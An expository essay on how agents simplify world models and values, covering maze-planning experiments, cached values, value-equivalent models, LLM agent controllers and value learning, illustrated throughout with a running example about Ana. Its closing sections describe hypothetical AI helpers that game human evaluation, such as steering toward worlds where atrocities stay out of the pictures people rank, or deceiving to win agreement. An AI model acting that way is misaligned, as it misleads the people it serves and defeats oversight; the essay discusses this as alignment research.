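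On average, the just-in-time method also represented fewer obstacles than value-guided construal. Suppose two routes look equally short, but an obstacle blocks one of them. Value-guided construal always includes the obstacle, because a planner who didn't know about it might take the blocked route. A just-in-time planner includes the obstacle only if it tries the blocked route first, so it represents half an obstacle on average.

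Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison treats mistakes. In one maze, value-guided construal included every obstacle, while the just-in-time method included about half. Leaving out any obstacle was disastrous for value-guided construal because its imaginary traveller can't change plans after walking into an obstacle and pushes against it forever. A real person would notice the obstacle and go round it. The just-in-time method can check the scene and replan, so it can safely start with a much less complete model.

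### Attention and eye movements

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that an obstacle's neighbours also affect whether people notice it. They reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people planned while looking at the centre of the screen and an eye-tracker checked that they did. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of the ones next to it, and this was true even of obstacles that didn't matter for the route.

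To account for this, they adjusted the predictions of value-guided construal by averaging each obstacle's probability of being in the construal with the mean probability of any neighbours within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle with a probability of 0.1 next to a relevant one with a probability of 0.9 would rise to 0.5. The adjusted model fitted people's awareness better in all three experiments. In the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or right, people's awareness was already closer to the ideal construal.

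A construal closer to the ideal didn't make people faster. They were quicker on the trials where value-guided construal explained less of their awareness. The new mazes may have been too easy for a poor construal to hurt performance much, since people solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds.

Several of these studies use awareness or memory as an indirect measure of what people represent. Someone could use an obstacle in a plan and then forget it, or remember it without having used it. The measures do agree, which makes this less of a concern. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between awareness of an obstacle and memory for it, and of 0.76 between awareness and the chance of uncovering it with the mouse, even though different people provided each measure.

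In the reviews published with *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, one reviewer suggested that people might just trace a path through the maze with their attention, which would spread to nearby obstacles. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that tracing the final path can't explain why Ho and colleagues' participants remembered relevant obstacles far from it better than irrelevant ones close to it. They acknowledged that people might also trace paths. The just-in-time model could be one way to reconcile the two views, because a planner who imagines several routes will meet obstacles far from the final one.

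Eye movements suggest that people don't always plan a route by imagining it from start to finish. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 34 people studied a map for 15 seconds and then had 30 seconds to steer a boat to two goals. The map showed three or six places where the goals might be. As they planned, their gaze tended to move closer to the boat's starting point, with shorter jumps and longer pauses. The best predictor of where they looked was how much a square mattered for keeping the map connected.

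This fits a planner who first settles the main stages of a journey and then works out the details. The just-in-time maze model simulates moving forward from the start, so it would need an extra step to produce this pattern. But people in this experiment were also uncertain about where the goals were, unlike people in the maze experiments.

### Things that aren't on the screen

Several features of the mazes and the ball task make just-in-time planning easy. Nothing moves while people plan, there is only one traveller or ball to follow, and at most a handful of objects matter. People can check the scene as they plan, and an object has an effect only if the traveller or ball touches it, so checking the area just ahead is enough.

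Some researchers have begun to use less restricted tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies value-guided construal to driving. A driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking may plan a manoeuvre that hits another car in the passing lane. The method uses how people drive to infer biases in what they pay attention to.

A driver can still look at a car in the next lane, but Ana can't look a step ahead to see whether something will affect her sister's gladness. And what matters to her needn't be close by. A single message from a friend made a stranger in Mumbai relevant to a question about her sister. Chen and colleagues suggest that people might search their memory or imagination in the same step-by-step way, but their experiments don't test this. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to planning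 about abstract things.

The experimenters also tell participants what to aim for, such as reaching the goal or predicting the right bucket. The results are evidence that people leave objects out of their world models, but the experiments don't test whether people leave out parts of what they value. Someone could ignore some objects when planning a route and still think about everyone she cares about when deciding whether to make the journey.

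In *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Lombrozo study causal models instead of visible scenes, which brings their work closer to Ana's situation. They argue that people prefer simpler causal models as long as the missing detail wouldn't affect their decisions. One of their examples is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets. A model that distinguishes scarlet from other reds predicts the pecking no better than one that only distinguishes red from not red, so the simpler model is preferable. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet targets, the simpler model would lose useful information.

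Information can also improve predictions without being useful for a decision. Suppose half of Ana's rainy days bring drizzle and half bring heavy rain, and her chance of being on time by car is 0.75 in drizzle and 0.65 in heavy rain. The train is better by 0.55 units in drizzle and by 1.05 in heavy rain. Telling the two apart would help her predict whether she would be on time by car, but she should take the train either way, so her model needs only "rain" and "dry". If drizzle didn't slow the car, the car would be better in drizzle and she would need the distinction.

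Kinney and Lombrozo tested their theory in five studies with 1,964 people and three supplementary studies with another 789. People generally preferred simpler causal claims, but less so when simplicity meant losing information. They were more willing to lose information that had no bearing on the decision. This held both when they evaluated claims and when they produced their own.

These results support the idea that people simplify variables they can't see according to what they have to decide. But the participants were explicitly considering causal claims, and they might not simplify in the same way when they plan without being asked about causes. Kinney and Lombrozo assume that people normally have only a fragmentary picture of how the world works, and build a more definite model when they need to reason about something specific.

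## Values and models prepared in advance

People in the maze experiments had to simplify each new maze as they met it. An agent that repeatedly faces similar decisions can do part of the thinking beforehand. Before her next visit, Ana could store what being on time is worth to her, or a smaller model of the journey that leaves out whatever doesn't change her choice.

### What a situation is worth

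Suppose a game lasts ten moves, has 100 possible positions and offers four options at each move. From any starting position there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of moves. Dynamic programming, a method popularised by Richard Bellman, starts from the end. The player works out the best last move from each position and stores what the position is worth. She uses those values to find the best second-to-last move, and so on back to the start. After 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 evaluations, she knows the best move in every position.

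Each step applies the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the highest expected utility the agent can get from situation s onwards, then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the utility that action a adds or subtracts immediately, and the sum runs over the situations s′ that could come next.

For Ana, if we leave out the stranger in Mumbai, arriving on time is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 units and arriving late is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. The train gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.20 = 7.30 and the car gives 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 3 = 7.25, so the situation before she leaves is worth 7.30.

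Ana can also store just the difference in value between arriving on time and arriving late, 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. This is a cached value, the result of an earlier evaluation that she reuses without recomputing it. Suppose someone offers her a taxi that is on time 97% of the time and costs 0.50 units more than driving. Without thinking about her sister, she can work out that the taxi beats the car by 0.12 × 5 − 0.50 = 0.10. This is more than the train's lead of 0.05, so she should take the taxi. The shortcut is valid as long as the way she travels affects her sister's gladness only through when she arrives.

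### When a stored value is out of date

Wentworth and Lorell include caching in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, but note that it makes the agent depart somewhat from the strict Bayesian ideal. The agent's stored values may conflict with one another or with its utility function.

An agent can often find a conflict between stored values without redoing all its work. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, …, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program that works out every number from scratch needs 832,039 additions to reach the 30th, while one that stores its results needs 28. If someone changes the stored 13 to 14, the program can detect the error from three entries, because 5 + 8 isn't 14. If every such check succeeds and the first two numbers are right, the whole list is right. The first two numbers have to be checked separately, because the list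 2, 2, 4, 6, 10 also passes every addition check.

The Bellman equation allows the same kind of local check because it relates each stored value to the values of the situations that could come next. The agent's utility for final outcomes serves as the base case, like the first two Fibonacci numbers.

Suppose Ana's sister has become more relaxed, and is now glad with probability 0.7 even when Ana is late. Being on time is now worth only 10 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1. If Ana still uses the old value of 5, she calculates that the train is better by 0.05. But the train adds only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units of gladness and costs 0.20, so her regret from taking it is 0.15, or 7.8 units a year if she visits every week. The old value would have done no harm if being on time were still worth more than 4, because the train would still be the better choice.

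Ana could find the mistake by comparing her stored value for arriving late, 3, with the value her model now gives, 10 × 0.7 = 7. But this works only if she has noticed that her sister has changed. If her model still uses the old probability of 0.3, it also gives 3, and both values are wrong.

When Ana corrects one value, she may also have to correct others she derived from it. For example, she may have counted 2.6 units a year in favour of a flat near the station, because the train beat the car by 0.05 on each weekly visit. That advantage is now gone. Wentworth and Lorell expect that an agent may need a lot of further thought to resolve an inconsistency it discovers.

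The check is much weaker for an outsider who doesn't know what Ana wants. He can make any set of stored values satisfy the Bellman equation by assuming that she likes or dislikes each step along the way by the right amount, r(s, a). He can rule out some sets of values only if he knows that she cares about nothing but the final outcome. In that case, a situation can't be worth more than the best one that could follow it. If she values a situation at 9 and everything that could come next at 7 or less, she has made a mistake, whichever outcomes she prefers.

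Experience can also correct stored values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation, and adjusts it after each attempt:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ].

Here R is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and α sets how far the value moves each time.

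Ana never observes her sister's gladness, so she would have to use her own estimate of it as the reward. Suppose α is 0.1 and she estimates after every late arrival that the visit was worth 7. Her stored value for being late rises from 3 to 3.4, then 3.76, then 4.08. Being on time seems to be worth less than 4 only after the third late arrival, and she then switches to the car. By train she is late on one visit in ten, so this takes about 30 visits, over which she loses about 4.5 units. If she had changed the probability in her model and recalculated, she could have switched immediately.

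### Cached or amortised?

A commenter on *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* argues that "amortised" would be a better word than "cached". Amortising a computation means spreading the work over many uses. "Cached" suggests that the agent looks up something it knows in a database, but earlier thinking often gives the agent a skill instead. The commenter's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose neural network learns to imitate the results of its own searches. The network then guides new searches and learns from those too.

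Chess programs use both kinds of preparation, as Sunehag (2026) explains in *From Grind to Grasp*. An endgame table stores the result of every position with only a few pieces left. A network trained on a chess engine's move values can play strongly without searching, even in positions that were not in its training data.

Sunehag also gives an example in which a short rule replaces a long calculation without storing any past cases. Each cell in a row contains 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. Finding the state of one cell after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates by direct simulation. But because 1,024 is a power of two, a single comparison gives the same answer. The cell will be 1 exactly when its starting value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right.

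Another commenter points out that the cached values are outputs of functions that take a lot of work to compute, not facts stored in a database, and that the agent computes most of them from other cached values. On this broad meaning of "cached", the two sides largely agree. But a table and a network still differ when a value is wrong or missing. Ana can replace her 5 with a 1 and leave everything else alone, whereas retraining a network to correct its answer in one situation may change its answers in others. A network will also produce an answer for an unfamiliar situation, while a table has no entry for it, so the agent can see that it has to think.

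### Models that keep only what value depends on

An agent can also store a smaller model and use it to calculate values when it needs them. Suppose Ana's model leaves out how the weather delays the car and just gives the car a 0.85 chance of being on time. The model still gives the right average values for two policies, or rules for what to do in each situation: always taking the train (7.30) and always taking the car (7.25). A model is value-equivalent for a stated set of policies if it gives the right values for them, even if it is wrong about the world.

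Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020. As Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, the model needs to be accurate only where values depend on it. The formal definition uses a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each situation. For every such policy π and function v, one step of the Bellman calculation must give the same result in the model, marked with a hat, as in the real environment:

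r̂(s, π) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, π) v(s′) = r(s, π) + Σ P(s′ | s, π) v(s′).

If the functions include the true values of the policies, the model gives those policies their true values. Each extra policy or function can rule out more models. If we include every policy and function, the model must have exactly the right expected rewards and probabilities, so we can't simplify it.

The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program published in 2020 that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games by planning with a model it had learned itself. The model turns the board or screen into a list of numbers and predicts how each move will change the list. From the list, it predicts the reward, the value of the position and which moves are worth considering. Training doesn't require the list to contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games,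 even though only AlphaZero had the rules programmed in. This is good evidence that such a model can support strong planning for the goal it was trained on, but it doesn't show that the model would be useful for a different goal.

Even the smallest value-equivalent model may be too large for a bounded agent to learn. In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy let the agent aim for an approximate one. They use rate-distortion theory, which describes how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of quality. Here the agent compresses the environment, and the loss is the error in the values. The agent can look for the simplest model that keeps the loss below a chosen limit, or for the best model that fits its capacity. They prove a regret bound for each version in tasks with fixed-length episodes.

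Ana faces a similar trade-off when she decides how much about the weather to include. Suppose again that half of her rainy days bring drizzle and half bring heavy rain:

| What Ana's model tells her about the day's weather | Information per visit | Utility lost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.27 |
| Rain or dry, right 80% of the time | 0.27 bits | 0.12 |
| Rain or dry | 0.97 bits | 0 |
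| Dry, drizzle or heavy rain | 1.37 bits | 0 |

She can ignore the weather if she can accept a loss of 0.30, and a rough forecast is enough if she can accept a loss of 0.15. The extra information in the most detailed model never improves her choice, because she should take the train in both kinds of rain.

### How much merging situations can cost

When Ana treats drizzle and heavy rain as the same thing, she merges two situations into one. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, give a bound on what this can cost. Let Q*(s, a) be the lowest expected total cost of finishing the task after taking action a in situation s. Suppose that for any two situations in the same group, and any action, these costs differ by at most ε. In each group, the agent takes the action with the lowest average cost. Its expected total cost is then at most

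2ε × (expected number of decisions)

above the lowest possible.

An action's average cost is within ε of its real cost in every situation in the group. The difference between two actions' average costs can therefore be off by up to 2ε, so the regret bound limits the agent's loss to 2ε per decision.

The bound requires that the original, unmerged situations contain everything that affects what happens next, and that costs add up over time. Some policy must be certain to finish the task, and never finishing must have an infinite expected cost. The averages must also use the true costs Q*, which a real agent would have to estimate.

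The bound can be very loose. Ana's visit is worth 6.75 units by car in drizzle and 6.25 in heavy rain, while by train it is worth 7.30 in both. The largest difference between the two kinds of rain is 0.5, so under the bound she could lose up to 1 unit by merging them, but she loses nothing because the train is better in both.

### When policies or goals change

A small model that is accurate for the policies it was made for can still undervalue a better one. Suppose Ana considers a third policy of driving on dry days and taking the train on wet ones. Its true value is 0.6 × 7.75 + 0.4 × 7.30 = 7.57. Her model leaves out weather, so it uses the car's average value of 7.25 even on dry days and puts the policy at 0.6 × 7.25 + 0.4 × 7.30 = 7.27. This is below the 7.30 she gets by always taking the train, so the model ranks the best of the three policies below her current one and gives her no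 reason to check the weather.

A change of goal can be worse. Suppose Ana's model has been reduced to the probability that her sister is glad, 0.75 by train and 0.725 by car. If she later has an appointment near her sister's house, she needs to know when she will arrive. She can't recover that by changing her utility function, because the model no longer contains arrival time.

Aronowitz argues that old values can survive in the way people divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that the dietary laws matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former life, because the way people divide up their options is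 part of how they value things.

One could reply that Masha has only kept a habit of thought, and would drop it if she noticed it led to worse lunches. Either way, she can fully update her explicit values and still choose from a list of options she drew up to serve the old ones. Checking her stored values against the Bellman equation wouldn't reveal this, because the equation only compares the options on the list.

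### What an agent must learn to cope with changes

A theorem by Richens and Everitt gives one answer to how much of the world an agent must model to do well under many changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces it with a thermostat. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to cold by making the room even colder. It worked before only because its surroundings stayed the same. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would need to track what causes what.

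The theorem concerns an agent whose utility function we know. We intervene on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or hiding some of the agent's observations, and tell the agent what we have done before it chooses a policy. If its regret is at most δ under every intervention in a large family, its policies together determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that its utility depends on. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

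The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent switches from one action to another. Imagine a doctor choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients who have a certain hidden condition and 20% of those who don't, while treatment B cures 60% of both. We set the probability α of the condition and tell the doctor what it is. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible should switch from B to A when

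0.9α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.6,

which gives α = 4/7, or about 0.57. A doctor who switches at some other point must have different implicit estimates of how well the treatments work. Each switching point gives one equation, and enough experiments give enough equations to recover the probabilities and the causal graph.

This is consistent with the success of value-equivalent models, because the agent has a different task in each result. Ana's model can leave out the weather if she only ever compares always driving with always taking the train in her usual climate. But if she moved somewhere that was always dry, she would keep taking the train, with a regret of 0.45 per visit. To keep her regret low in both wet and dry climates, she would have to account for how rain affects the car.

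The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that its utility depends on, so it doesn't directly cover Ana, whose choice affects when she arrives. It also allows for exceptions where effects cancel exactly, as they do with the stranger in Mumbai. Ana chooses the same way whatever the probability p that he is well, so nobody could work out p by watching how she travels. An agent can therefore have zero regret without an opinion about the variables that cancel. As Levine notes, the theorem also doesn't show how, or even whether, the causal model is represented inside the agent.

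Levine also reports a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel about changing goals. If an agent can pursue a large enough family of multi-step goals, its policy determines the probabilities of its actions' effects on the environment. The error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain together n smaller ones. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore use a much less complete model than one that must be ready for many.

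### Predicting which option will win

Some AI agents develop machine-learning programs by writing many versions, running each one and keeping the best. A single run can take hours, so to save time an agent can ask a language model to predict how two programs would run, and then choose between them. Lee and colleagues propose skipping the prediction and training a model to estimate directly which program will score higher.

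The central theorem is that no agent that first predicts how a program will run can beat the best possible rule for choosing directly from the task description and the code. The prediction uses only the description and the code, which the agent already has, so it can't add information about which program will win. The theorem does not apply if the agent gathers new evidence, for example by trying a program on a small part of the data.

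But a bounded agent may be unable to find the best possible rule. The barometer calculation also gave Ana no new evidence, but it was worth 0.27 units because she couldn't see the answer without working it out. Lee and colleagues accept that reasoning can help a limited model in this way. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether prediction helps in practice.

Errors can also accumulate across stages. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a run has 20 stages, and the predicted probabilities at each stage can be wrong by up to 0.01. The expected score can then be wrong by up to 0.20, which allows a regret of up to 0.40. If the agent instead estimated each score directly to within 0.05, its regret would be at most 0.10. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the direct method will do better.

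A model trained to predict everything can also lead to the wrong choice. In one example, the first program succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each run also records ten yes/no details unrelated to success, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the first program and 90% of the time for the second. Suppose the model can use only one probability per program for all eleven entries. The best fit is about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so choosing by the model's predictions always selects the worse program. A model fitted only to success would give the first program the higher probability.

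Lee and colleagues tested their approach by training a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. The model picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, and in 71.5% of the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in its training data. Before this training, the model scored 54.5%, and general-purpose language models scored between 53% and 62%.

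They then used ForeCritic in three existing agents on ten tasks:

| Agent | Average score before | Average score with ForeCritic | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 4.4 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 7.5 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 4.7 |

Each agent did each task only once, so small differences in score mean little. The general-purpose models also hadn't trained on thousands of real results. A fairer test of the main claim would be to train one model to predict runs and another to pick winners, using the same data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the two kinds of training at the same scale.

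Picking the program most likely to win can also fail to maximise expected utility. Suppose one program always scores 0.60, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second is more likely to win, but its expected score is only about 0.31. ForeCritic estimates the probability of winning, so it would choose the second program even if its estimates were perfect. Maximising the expected score would require a model trained to predict the score itself.

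### Solving recurring decisions once

Customer-support agents often face the same decision in different conversations. Vatsa and Eiers studied language-model agents that help simulated customers with phone problems. They reduced each conversation to a few facts, such as the kind of problem, whether it was fixed and which check came next. In 1,721 conversations, the agents sent 18,254 different messages, but these fell into 69 situations, and none of the last 179 conversations added a new one.

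One approach uses records of past conversations to estimate the probability of each outcome and the cost of each action, then solves for the policy with the lowest expected cost. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out this policy. It calls the language model only when the stored policy doesn't cover a situation or the reply needs new wording.

For example, suppose a customer can't send picture messages. Mobile roaming is a problem in 75% of cases and takes one turn of the conversation to check. Airplane mode is a problem in 50% of cases and also takes one turn, and a network setting is a problem in 50% and takes two. A phone can have more than one of these faults. The controller checks them in descending order of probability per turn, so it starts with roaming, then airplane mode, then the network setting. Over eight past cases, this order would have taken 21 turns, and the other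 five orders would have taken between 22 and 30.

To find out whether language models choose badly because they misjudge the probabilities, Vatsa and Eiers used a simulated coding job with 46 situations, where they could calculate the expected cost of every policy:

| How the agent chose its actions | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Policy solved from the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Policy solved from the language model's estimates | 29.94 |
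| Language model chose each action after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Language model chose each action quickly | 32.96 |

A policy based on the model's estimates did as well as one based on the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it had to choose actions itself. However, the language models in this test were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Claude had also written the simulated world, including its true probabilities. The list of situations was designed to contain everything the policy needed. An older version of Claude made the reasoned choices, so a newer one might have come closer to 29.94 minutes. A controller that also tracked hidden variables did better still, taking about 27.9 minutes.

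In one set of 114 phone-support tasks, the small model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 on its own and 109 with the controller, while its average number of model calls per conversation fell from 20.9 to 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, solved 110 alone and 112 with the controller, and its average fell from 16.9 calls to 0.25.

Finding the best order contributed little to this. In another set of 114 tasks, the small model solved 102 with the optimised order and 97 with a random one. Without the controller, the model had mostly failed by handing customers over to a human before trying everything, which the controller prevented. The results are therefore good evidence that carrying out a stored policy reliably helps, but much weaker evidence that computing the optimal policy does.

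Storing decisions also helps less when the work is less repetitive. When the agent had to fix problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, the controller could decide what to do from its stored facts on only 15% to 22% of turns. With the controller, the agent succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, no more than with a simple rule that stopped it after its first passing test.

The controller calls the language model when it meets a situation it has never seen, but this doesn't help when the value of a familiar situation has changed. Ana's late arrivals are an example, because she has been late before and has a stored value for it. Vatsa and Eiers store costs separately from probabilities, so when a cost changes, a designer can solve for a new policy without collecting more data, but only after someone notices the change. They also warn that a fixed policy stops learning, and that people who deal with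 it often could work out how it decides and exploit it.

### When storing an answer is worth the work

Sunehag studies agents that can do only a limited amount of work. He measures how much work a stored item saves by comparing the least work needed to reach a given result with and without it. The result must be the same in both cases, so an outdated value that leads the agent to the wrong choice doesn't count as a saving, even if using it takes little work.

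A saving on one task also doesn't settle whether the agent should keep the item. Suppose it takes C units of work to produce, saves Δ units each time and needs κ units of upkeep each time. If all work counts equally, it is worth producing for H future tasks when

H(Δ − κ) > C.

Working out the value of being on time might reduce Ana's utility by 0.10. If having that value stored then adds 0.02 per visit and remembering it subtracts 0.01 per visit, storing it is worthwhile only if she makes more than ten visits. But a stored item can stop being worth keeping if the agent uses it less and less often. If it is useful only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but remembering it reduces utility on every task, the total loss will eventually exceed the total gain.

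Sunehag also compares maintaining a stored item with rebuilding it when it is lost. If an item has a 2% chance of being lost before each task and takes 30 units of work to rebuild, the expected work of rebuilding is 0.6 units per task. Preventing the loss is worthwhile only if it takes less work than that per task.

An outdated value is harder to deal with than a lost one, because the agent may not know that anything is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each visit that Ana's sister changes in a way that would cost Ana 0.15 units per visit until she noticed, and that finding out reduces her utility by 0.02. If Ana checks every n visits, her average loss per visit is about

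0.00075(n + 1) + 0.02/n,

which is lowest when n is 5. She should trust her stored value most of the time and ask her sister about it roughly once every five visits.

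## Acting on another agent's values when most of them are never evaluated

Ana can correct an outdated value about her sister's gladness because that gladness is a variable in her own world model. Suppose she now asks an assistant, either a person or an AI system, to plan her visits. The assistant's world model may have no variable for gladness.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in a helper's model, correspond to the latent variables in the model of the person being helped. To Ana, gladness feels like something in her sister that she can find out about, rather than part of a model. Her variable is a pointer in this sense, and the helper has to work out what it points to.

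A latent variable in another agent's values sometimes corresponds to nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, a helper who knows there are no ghosts can't satisfy that wish. Other latent variables correspond to real patterns. Examining one tree tells you about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern we call "tree".

A helper that plans with the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own model, the person's utility may be undefined there. An agent that replaces its own model has a similar problem, but it can compare its old and new models. A helper usually has to infer the person's model from what the person says and does.

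### Values that leave no trace in behaviour

The assistant could try to learn Ana's values by watching her. Her choices between train and car depend on how much she cares about her sister's gladness compared with the fare. But the assistant can't infer p, the probability that the stranger in Mumbai is well, or w, the value she places on his being well, from those choices, because lazy evaluation lets her ignore both. If she gave to charity, her donations would be some evidence of how much she values other people's being well, but only for people her money could reach.

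This would do no harm if the assistant had only Ana's options. But suppose it has an hour to spare and can do one of two things. It can find a better connection, which raises the train's chance of arriving on time from 0.90 to 0.98. Being on time is worth 5 units to Ana, so this gains 0.40. Or it can send a doctor to the stranger. If he is unwell, the visit has an even chance of making him well, so the expected gain is 0.5(1 − p)w:

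| Gain from sending the doctor | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| w = 10 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Ana would travel the same way in all four cases, but the assistant should find the connection if w is 1 and send the doctor if w is 10. If it took her behaviour to mean that w was zero, it could lose her 2.10 units, and it would accept any amount of harm to the stranger in return for a slightly better connection. The assistant also needs an estimate of p, which Ana never had to make.

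An observer who knows what an agent wants may also be unable to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows that in its current setting the first succeeds in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. The patients then also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well, but one predicts success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. The AI could have either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will now prefer.

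Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one choice in the new setting. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are harmful or unfair. Richens and Everitt's theorem about recovering an agent's causal model is more encouraging because it assumes we can see what the agent does under a large family of interventions.

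### Asking the person

If the helper can't learn enough about someone's values by watching them, it can ask. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The AI doesn't yet know that this matters, so the pictures don't show it prominently, and the person ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide. When a mass grave appears, it is probably in a picture of a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people object to mass graves in the news, and choose worlds where the killing stays hidden.

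The AI has learned the person's estimate of their utility instead of the utility itself. Ana would make the same mistake if she planned to make her sister smile. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes the person's values refer to something real. Otherwise, the estimate could not be wrong.

Demski, in a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, points out that even a perfect model of the person's judgement wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the person's blind spots. A siren world is one that a search has selected for looking good, and it may not be good. Suppose a plan has 100 features, each worth 1 unit if the planner gets it right, and the person can inspect only ten. An ordinary plan gets half of the features right, including five of those ten. If the planner can fix each of the other five visible features by getting three more hidden ones wrong, the person's score for the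 plan rises from 5 to 10 while its true value falls from 50 to 40. The discount that corrects the optimizer's curse wouldn't help, because shrinking every plan's score by the same proportion would still leave the siren plan on top.

Another remedy is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of their outcomes. The AI would then try to maximise

E[u(X) | do(X_AI = x)],

where x is the AI's action and the expectation uses the person's own model. Wentworth thinks this might work for an ideal reasoner, but he gives three reasons why it fails for people. We can't work out all the effects of the action, our models may predict them wrongly, and the action may not fit into our models at all. A thinker from before modern science, for example, might have no place in their model for genetic engineering. Ana could rank the train, the car and perhaps the doctor's visit, but she couldn't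 rank a plan that changed ten thousand shipping routes. So ranking actions works best for small, familiar actions, where she least needs help.

The person could also have help with the evaluation. We would then have to define what it would mean for someone to evaluate their values more fully than they can, which Demski calls the problem of amplified values. The proposals he lists include debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an option and a human judges, and iterated amplification, in which the answer is whatever the person would say with help from other people who had the same kind of help.

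Demski thinks debate looks promising if, as Stuart Armstrong hypothesizes, every terrible world has some flaw that someone could describe and that would make a human reject it. An opponent in a debate would then only have to find that flaw. But the plan with 100 features may be a difficult case, because each of its fifteen neglected features is a minor fault and the human would have to add them up.

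### Helpers with better concepts

Demski's main example of mismatched models is depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes its symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans couldn't understand this second model, and an AI used it and had no variable for depression. The AI might know much more about how to help, but "get rid of depression" wouldn't refer to anything in its model. The AI would be wrong to aim at convincing people they were cured, and it would waste what it knows if it planned with the human model.

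Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the helper should notice this and not act on the best of the poor ones. He also sees no strong reason for the person being helped to want a translation. By their own standards, the person should want the helper's estimate of the latent to track its true value, even if it differs from their own estimate. A helper that aimed at agreement would have a reason to deceive.

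This lets the person trust the helper's judgement over their own. Suppose Ana thinks that she reads her sister's mood correctly 80% of the time, that the assistant does so 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Before either reading, the probability that her sister is glad is 0.75. If Ana reads "glad" and the assistant reads "not glad", the probability falls to about 0.39. If the readings are the other way round, it rises to about 0.93. Ana should side with the assistant both times, even if she can't follow its reasoning. But she first needs evidence that it is right 95% of the time, which is hard to get for something nobody observes directly.

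Demski also reworks the ghost example so that learning there are no ghosts doesn't settle what to value. In this version, someone explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation, keep only the values they never explained by ghosts, such as pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway. If they already trusted one of these reactions, a helper could learn it and act on it. The problem is harder if they don't trust any reaction they can foresee and would want to think carefully first.

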